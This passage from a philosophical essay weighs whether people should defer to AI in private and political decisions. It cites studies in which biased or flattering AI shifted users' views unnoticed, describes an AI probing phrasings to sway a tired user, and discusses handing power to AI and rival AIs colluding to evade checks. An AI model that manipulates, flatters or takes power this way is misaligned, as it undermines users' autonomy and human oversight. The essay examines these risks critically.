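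$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.19} \approx 0.83$$

On these figures, his regret would be even better evidence. Only 5% of the people it helped would regret signing, compared with 81% of those it harmed, so if he regretted signing, there would be about a 94% chance that it had harmed him. Maya therefore needs to know whether people who were doing badly under the AI would notice and say so, which she can't learn from a survey of contented people.

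Maya would learn more from people who had lived both ways than from people who knew only one arrangement. If a woman had spent three years under an AI and then three years running her own affairs, her preference would have had time to shift in both directions. The order might still affect what she thought, so Maya should also look for people who had done the reverse. Agreements that are hard to leave produce few such people, whereas revocable delegation could produce many.

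### The date on which someone is asked

Kanwal and Tran try to make later approval into a requirement that an AI system has to meet. They treat a person's preferences as one of the things a system changes, so they want limits on how it may change them. One limit is "reflective endorsement", which we can write as

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\,\theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *τ* is the course of events up to a date *T*, and *θ_T* is what the person prefers on that date. *D* measures how dissatisfied she then is with *τ*. It is high if she would judge that some readily available change to *τ* would have been better. The system meets the requirement if *D* is no more than the tolerance *ε*.

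Suppose Maya signs, and her wish to decide fades as in the model. We can measure her dissatisfaction by how much better she thinks it would have been to keep control:

| Years after signing | Value she puts on deciding | Total for keeping control | Life under the AI | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 56.4 | 55 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 55.1 | 55 | 0.1 |
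| 5 | 3.3 | 53.3 | 55 | None |

With a tolerance of 1, the AI fails if we ask Maya after one or two years and passes if we ask her after three, even though it hasn't become any better at choosing drugs or jobs. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their requirement is "horizon-relative" and use a single date for simplicity. They mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period, or add up regret while giving some dates less weight. Requiring endorsement throughout the first five years would at least prevent the AI from passing just because Maya had stopped caring.

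Measured dissatisfaction also depends on which changes count as readily available, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. After ten years under the agreement, Maya may be unable to run her own affairs. If designers then decided that keeping control was no longer a real alternative, her measured dissatisfaction would fall because the agreement had removed the option she would have preferred.

In addition to endorsement, Kanwal and Tran propose "bounded influence", a limit on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone. This limit needs a baseline. After five years under the AI, Maya values deciding at 3.3, which is 6.7 less than she does now and 13.4 less than she would have after five years of keeping control. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest that in education it might be the influence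 of a human tutor. Both ways of living would change Maya, so neither is a neutral baseline.

Maya still has some reason to act on her current preference. If she would approve of either choice afterwards, that approval gives her no reason to set aside what she wants now. Whether she can count the full 10 depends on whether her wish to decide is more like Bykvist's taste for fermented cabbage or his wish to be honest.

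### Where the preference came from

Even a preference that never changed might have been instilled by someone else. Buijsman and colleagues object that accounts of autonomy based only on present endorsement assume that the person formed her values in an acceptable way. Christman, who disagreed with Frankfurt about whether origins matter, gave three conditions for forming a desire acceptably, which Mele (2020) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person didn't resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance wasn't due to something that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational.

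Suppose Maya used the AI as an adviser for two years before she wanted to sign. It praised her good sense whenever she took its advice and mentioned her losses in the crash whenever she didn't. Now she reads the old conversations. If she is angry and thinks she would have stopped it if she had noticed, her wish to defer fails the first condition. If she doesn't mind, we have to ask whether two years of flattery are the reason. Christman's second condition is meant to rule out that kind of influence on her reaction.

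Maya's wish for control needs the same examination. At nine, she didn't notice that she was learning her father's contempt for people who paid others to mend their roofs. Looking back, she might hate how he taught her independence and still be glad she is independent. That combination is awkward for Christman's first condition. He later asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from the trait itself once she understood how she acquired it. By that test, Maya's independence could be her own even though she would never raise a child as her father raised her.

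Alfred Mele's account rests on an example from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth is equally talented but cares about other things too, so their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth then endorses her new values as fully as Ann endorses hers. Mele thinks Beth's values aren't autonomously hers, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her mental life and left her practically unable to get rid of them. The case would be different if she had arranged the brainwashing herself. Asking both women to reflect on their values wouldn't reveal the problem, since both would endorse them.

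An AI that shows Maya its record on choosing funds gives her something to evaluate. One that tests thousands of phrasings to find those that make her agree when she is tired late at night is closer to the dean's brainwashers. But a father who met every request for help with a day of silence would also have bypassed his daughter's judgement. Status can have a similar effect. A senior manager may have spent so long among people who never take instructions that he feels humiliated by the idea of an AI choosing his pension fund. Under Mele's other condition, he isn't in Beth's position if he can drop the feeling once he recognises it.

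Jon Elster, a social theorist, described another way in which preferences can go wrong in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because the fox has unknowingly adjusted what he wants to what he can get. Suppose Maya's employer announces that an AI will run everyone's pension from next year, and she then concludes that she never cared about running hers. There is reason to suspect that her indifference is adaptive. There is similar reason to suspect the opinion of a neighbour who can't afford the AI and says that only weak people would want one.

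Elster distinguished sour grapes from deliberately learning to like what one can have, as someone might do after moving to a small town. He thought that people with sour grapes usually think less of the option they can't get, whereas people who adjust deliberately think more of the option they have. So if Maya signs, her later saying that she loves having her evenings free would be a better sign than her saying that deciding was always overrated. Elster also noticed the opposite error, wanting something because one can't have it. Some wishes for control may be like that, and would fade soon after the person got her bank password back.

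These tests don't favour either preference in general. Everyone's wish to decide or to defer has a history, and if an upbringing were enough to disqualify it, nobody would have a preference of her own. But a company that runs an AI can make money when people defer to it, while Maya's father gained nothing from her wanting to mend her own roof. That gives Maya a reason to look harder at how she came to want to defer, though it doesn't make the wish any less hers.

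### What AI use does to people's preferences

Looking harder helps only if Maya can notice that her values have shifted. Buijsman and colleagues treat this ability as a basic condition for the shift to be authentic, but people often don't notice. They describe a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI that leaned one way. Their posts followed the AI's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. The experiment had a control group, so it is good evidence that the AI caused the change. But an opinion about social media is probably much easier to change than a settled wish to run one's own life.

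*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) summarises three more recent studies, all from 2025, that concern personal matters. Cheng and colleagues found that talking to a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Separate randomised trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues found that sustained use of AI had no discernible long-term benefit for people's psychological and social well-being. Luettgau and colleagues also found that people readily followed the AI's personal advice.

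Sharma and McCain, who work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with its AI, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, a language model read and rated the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, that replaced users' value judgements with the AI's, or in which users handed over actions that ought to express their values. Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom reveals someone's real values. They don't count deference as disempowering in itself, and note that adults sometimes enter relationships of authority voluntarily.

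Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) or health (about 5%) than in those about software (under 1%). Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Others asked the AI what to do before almost every action.

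In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. This is partly to be expected, since the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs of harm. But approval was still above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

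A thumbs up also records a judgment made within minutes of the exchange. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may show a weakness in training AI on people's short-term preferences, but that they could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Their data can't separate these explanations, because users rated whole conversations without seeing a different answer for comparison. The people who give ratings may also be unusual. Disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in the AI or in the people rating it.

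The study also examined each conversation on its own, so it couldn't show whether anyone's wish to decide for themselves weakened over months of use. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how strong that wish was, assign some of them to rely heavily on an AI for a year, and then ask everyone again. They should repeat the question after the group that relied on the AI had spent some months without it.

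Maya can try a small version of this before she signs. She could stop using the AI for three months and see whether she still wants to defer to it. Then she could let it make her minor decisions for three months, while keeping the power to take them back, and see whether she still wants to decide for herself. If her wish to defer disappears without the AI there to encourage it, or her wish for control disappears after she sees her bills paid correctly without her, she should hesitate to base thirty years on that wish.

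## When the choice is made for many people at once

Maya can stop her trial whenever she likes, and nobody else has to join it. But if a country gives an AI authority over its laws and armies, the AI governs everyone there, including people who didn't want this. Frankfurt's account can help Maya work out whether she endorses her own wish to decide or defer. However, it describes one person's will, and no one person can cede control of a society.

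### Sixty people who would defer and forty who would not

Imagine an island of 100 adults who make their own laws. After thinking it over, 60 want a better judge to decide and 40 want to keep governing themselves.

The 60 islanders who want to defer to the AI can let it manage their savings while the other 40 manage their own, and nobody needs to vote. The same goes for most medical treatment, since one islander can let the AI choose her heart drug while her neighbour chooses his with his cardiologist. But the coast road can have only one speed limit, and the island can't both surrender to a hostile fleet and fight it.

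| Decision | Can both groups get their way? |
|---|---|
| Savings | Yes, unless the AI sells the same shares for 60 people in one morning and the price falls for everyone |
| Heart treatment | Yes |
| Vaccination in an epidemic | Partly, because each person's choice affects whom she infects |
| Criminal law | No, because one code binds all 100 |
| Defence | No, because the island either fights or doesn't |

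Personal voting agents would not make lawmaking divisible. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a scheme in which each citizen has an AI agent, fitted to her preferences and habits, that could vote for her. The 60 could send their agents and the 40 could vote in person. But if each agent votes as its owner would have, the 60 avoid voting in person without getting a better judge. If all 60 agents follow the same better judge, they vote the same way and win every time, so the 40 can still vote but never affect a result.

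The island could also share power between people and the AI. The same work cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of the sample approved of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. If weight works like votes, a proposal that the AI supports needs just over a third of the politicians to pass, and one that it opposes needs just over two-thirds. Each group on the island would get only part of what it asked for.

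Suppose the islanders vote 60 to 40 to give the AI authority over the law. Saying that the island endorses the arrangement would only mean that 60 islanders do. In Frankfurt's sense, people endorse their own desires, so the 60 can't endorse anything for Ben, who voted against. Ben may still endorse majority rule. He has paid taxes he voted against for years, and he may think he has a reason to accept this result too. But he accepted those taxes partly because he could campaign against them again the next year. He can endorse majority rule without agreeing that a majority may give the AI this authority permanently.

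If the island requires a two-thirds majority, the 60 also have a complaint, because 40 people can keep everyone under a system that most islanders don't want. Their loss is easier to undo, since they can hold another vote, and meanwhile the islanders can adopt the AI's proposals one at a time. But the loss could still be very large if, for example, the AI would have kept the island out of a war, because a later vote can't undo the war's damage.

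### Governing oneself and belonging to a people that does

Ben might want to run his own life, or he might want to belong to a people that makes its own laws. A person can have or want one without the other. A farmer under colonial rule may manage his land as he likes while foreign officials govern his country. If Maya signs her agreement, an AI will choose her job, but she will still have a vote in every election. Someone who would never let an AI choose her surgeon may not care who sets the fishing quotas.

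Ben's savings move when he decides to move them, but his vote on a law changes the result only if the other 99 islanders are almost evenly split. In a country of 50 million voters, this practically never happens. No citizen of a democracy has the last word on its laws, so Ben's second wish isn't for sovereignty in Enoch's sense. He would lose his part in something people do together, like a singer whose choir has decided to play recordings instead. Nobody could pick out the singer's voice before, and he can still sing at home, but he has lost something he cared about.

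The comparison also shows that his claim on the others is weak. Ben can't have a self-governing people unless others want to take part, just as a singer can't make 60 people sing if they would rather listen. He can more reasonably ask the 60 not to put a ruler over him. Perhaps the 40 could move to the north shore and make their own laws there. Each community would then have even its own criminal law, but the two would still share a river and a fishing ground and face the same enemy fleet.

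### Preferences about how other people live

Some of the islanders' preferences are about their neighbours. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about autonomy) called preferences about the goods and opportunities other people will have "external", and those about what a person will have herself "personal". He thought that counting external preferences in a social decision could stop us from treating people as equals. In one of his examples, a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, their support makes each swimmer's wish count for more than a theatregoer's.

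The 60 votes for the AI could include many like these. Suppose 35 of the 60 don't mind who makes the laws they live under, but think their neighbours vote foolishly. And suppose seven of the 40 against it never vote, but would despise an island that gave up voting. If we leave out these preferences, the count changes from 60–40 in favour of the AI to 33–25 against it.

External preferences can cause trouble even over savings. Amartya Sen demonstrated the general problem in 1970 with a prudish man, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. We can adapt his puzzle by supposing the AI has room for one more client. Ben thinks ceding control is degrading, but he would rather do it himself than watch Rosa enjoy it. Rosa wants the place, but she would prefer that Ben have it because he invests so badly.

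| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Nobody signs | Only Ben signs | Only Rosa signs |
| Rosa | Only Ben signs | Only Rosa signs | Nobody signs |

If each of them decides about their own money, Rosa chooses between "only Rosa signs" and "nobody signs", and she prefers to sign. Ben chooses between "only Ben signs" and "nobody signs", and he prefers that nobody does. So "only Rosa" beats "nobody", and "nobody" beats "only Ben". But both of them would rather that Ben signed than Rosa, so if we respect what they agree on, "only Ben" beats "only Rosa", and every option loses to another. Sen proved that no method of social choice can guarantee people even a small area of private decision and also respect every unanimous preference, if it has to work whatever people want.

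The puzzle disappears if neither Ben nor Rosa minds what the other does. Rosa signs, Ben doesn't, and both are content. But the 40 may want to save their neighbours from dependence, and the 60 may want to save theirs from bad investments. For savings and treatment, it seems right not to count these wishes about other people's choices, even when they are kind.

This doesn't work for the law. Even an islander who only wants good laws for herself is asking for laws that will also bind Ben, and Ben's wish for a self-governing people is partly a wish about what she does. If we excluded every preference that concerned other people, few preferences on either side would be left to count.

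### Would a handoff disenfranchise people?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks virtuous and very capable AIs should make most high-stakes decisions, and considers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans. One answer is that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives, few people object that children can't vote, and no one thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that taking part in democracy is valuable only for its results, though the essay doesn't discuss the literature on this in detail.

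These comparisons seem weaker than they look, because voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up and get the vote, and someone who leaves cancer research to experts can still help remove the health minister. One reader replied with an AI-written critique, arguing that the two sides disagree about exactly this question of whether quality matters more. That fairly describes Ben's position, since he could admit that the AI would make better laws and still object to it.

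Another answer is a compromise in which humans would keep full control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. People who care little about the distant future would give up little, since those resources would take a very long time to reach. This is the north shore arrangement on a much larger scale, and it might satisfy many people like Ben. But it divides territory between humans and AIs, and the 60 and the 40, who are all humans, would still disagree about who should make the laws on their island.

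The essay's most radical answer is that AIs may have claims of their own. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future minds to be digital, and suggests that giving them political rights would be one good way to hand off decisions. As their numbers grew, they would make nearly all the decisions. On this view, refusing the handoff would disenfranchise most people, if digital minds count as people. The essay cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, and argues that a handoff could benefit billions of beings for every human who lost influence.

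Suppose 900 digital minds join the island's 100 voters. Humans then have a tenth of the votes, so their 60 to 40 split hardly matters. Ben's ideal of a people governing itself gives him a reason to count the newcomers as part of the people if the island's laws can harm them. But he should ask who made them. One reader objected that companies and governments can rewrite an AI's whole mind, so powerful groups would produce digital voters as fast as they could and tell them how to vote. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the proposal covers only handoffs to wise and virtuous AIs. The reader replied that an AI's virtue doesn't help if somebody else can change it.

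As a safeguard, the essay suggests handing over power only when the leading AIs from rival companies agree on a plan and investigators have checked for collusion. The same reader thought a conspiracy could evade this safeguard, since it would need only a few people. The reader also doubted that there would be so many digital minds, because developers might prefer to build a few enormous ones. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even a small chance of a few people making vast numbers of digital minds means that such minds make up most of the expected total. Even if that's a good reason to plan for them, it's a poor reason to take votes from people who already exist.

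Another, more sympathetic reader distinguished having agency in one's own life from the question of which humans, if any, control the biggest decisions in society. This reader pointed out that most people have almost no political power now and might live more freely under a benevolent AI emperor. Even a benevolent emperor would not satisfy Ben if he wants to belong to a people that governs itself, but he could accept one if he only wants to run his own life, as long as it left his private life alone and nobody could make it interfere.

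### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer presents a thought experiment that suggests what each group might get if the AI were vastly more intelligent than any human. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve the ants' interests, as the ants understand them. He tells the story through short memoirs by these humans and asks whether the ants should be pleased with the result.

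In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and some predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. In another, the humans may also act, but only in ways that ants can recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal drug because no ant could understand what they were doing, and many colonies collapse. This is a problem for the 40, who might hope to take an AI's advice and approve each of its actions. If the AI's abilities are far enough above ours, requiring our approval may rule out the help we need most.

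The 60 don't fare much better. In a later memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. An engineer who works on the spaceships hasn't had time to study all the theories about what ants would want, but knows the Council was divided. Conitzer isn't sure the question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant. So people who defer to a better judge may find that the judge is a committee that is divided, as they were, over something they can't follow.

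Another memoir resembles the compromise about the solar system. The humans treat the Ant Hill as sacred and leave it as it is, while they spread across the galaxy to protect it. The ants are safe but don't know that other planets exist. Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to visit some, even if that meant changing the hill slightly.

All this depends on the AI being as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Conitzer says many researchers may have more modest systems in mind. If people could follow the AI's reasoning with enough effort and help, he says, they could still contribute usefully to decisions. He also thinks we might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligent AI if there are moral facts for it to discover. But he asks whether we would accept its decision if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards.

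### What people tell pollsters

The island's 60–40 majority for deferring is invented, and most surveys suggest that real majorities lean the other way. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. Asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in "making decisions about how to govern the country", 60% said no role and 27% said a big or small one. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, and 23% said a great deal or a fair amount, while 64% said not much or not at all.

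The figures in Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) are very different. The pollster surveyed 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 in the autumn of 2025 for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. According to The Washington Times (2025), the pollster asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control the majority of policy decisions. Of those surveyed, 41% supported the idea and 49% opposed it.

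The respondents were younger than Kennedy and colleagues' sample, and the wording encouraged them to imagine a better AI than today's. Some may also have been expressing opposition to their lawmakers more than support for the AI. Support was 55% among conservatives and 28% among liberals, and a political scientist told the newspaper that the poll reflected dissatisfaction with human government more than optimism about technology. Someone who would give power to anyone other than the current lawmakers doesn't have a considered preference to defer to a better judge.

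The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people in many countries about AI. In one round, with 1,103 participants from 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community's decisions to be handled, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, and about half (49.7%) wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

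Many of these people seem to care who decides, apart from how good the decisions are. But the two questions weren't quite parallel, because one was about representatives and the other about community decisions. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so many participants may have disliked having anyone decide for them, not AI in particular. The sample was also young and recruited online, and the Collective Intelligence Project warns that it doesn't represent any country's population.

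People are wary of AI authority over individuals as well. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, recruited online rather than randomly selected. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, loans, hiring, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. More would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

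Many people also refuse to hand over decisions that wouldn't affect their neighbours. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) surveyed 3,010 adults in ten European countries, and 81.2% said they wouldn't let an AI manage their personal finances. Asked whether they would prefer "a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or an AI boss who is flawless", 90.3% chose the human. If they took the question literally, they were accepting worse decisions to have a human make them. But some probably didn't believe an AI could be flawless, and others may have wanted a boss who would notice when they were having a bad week.
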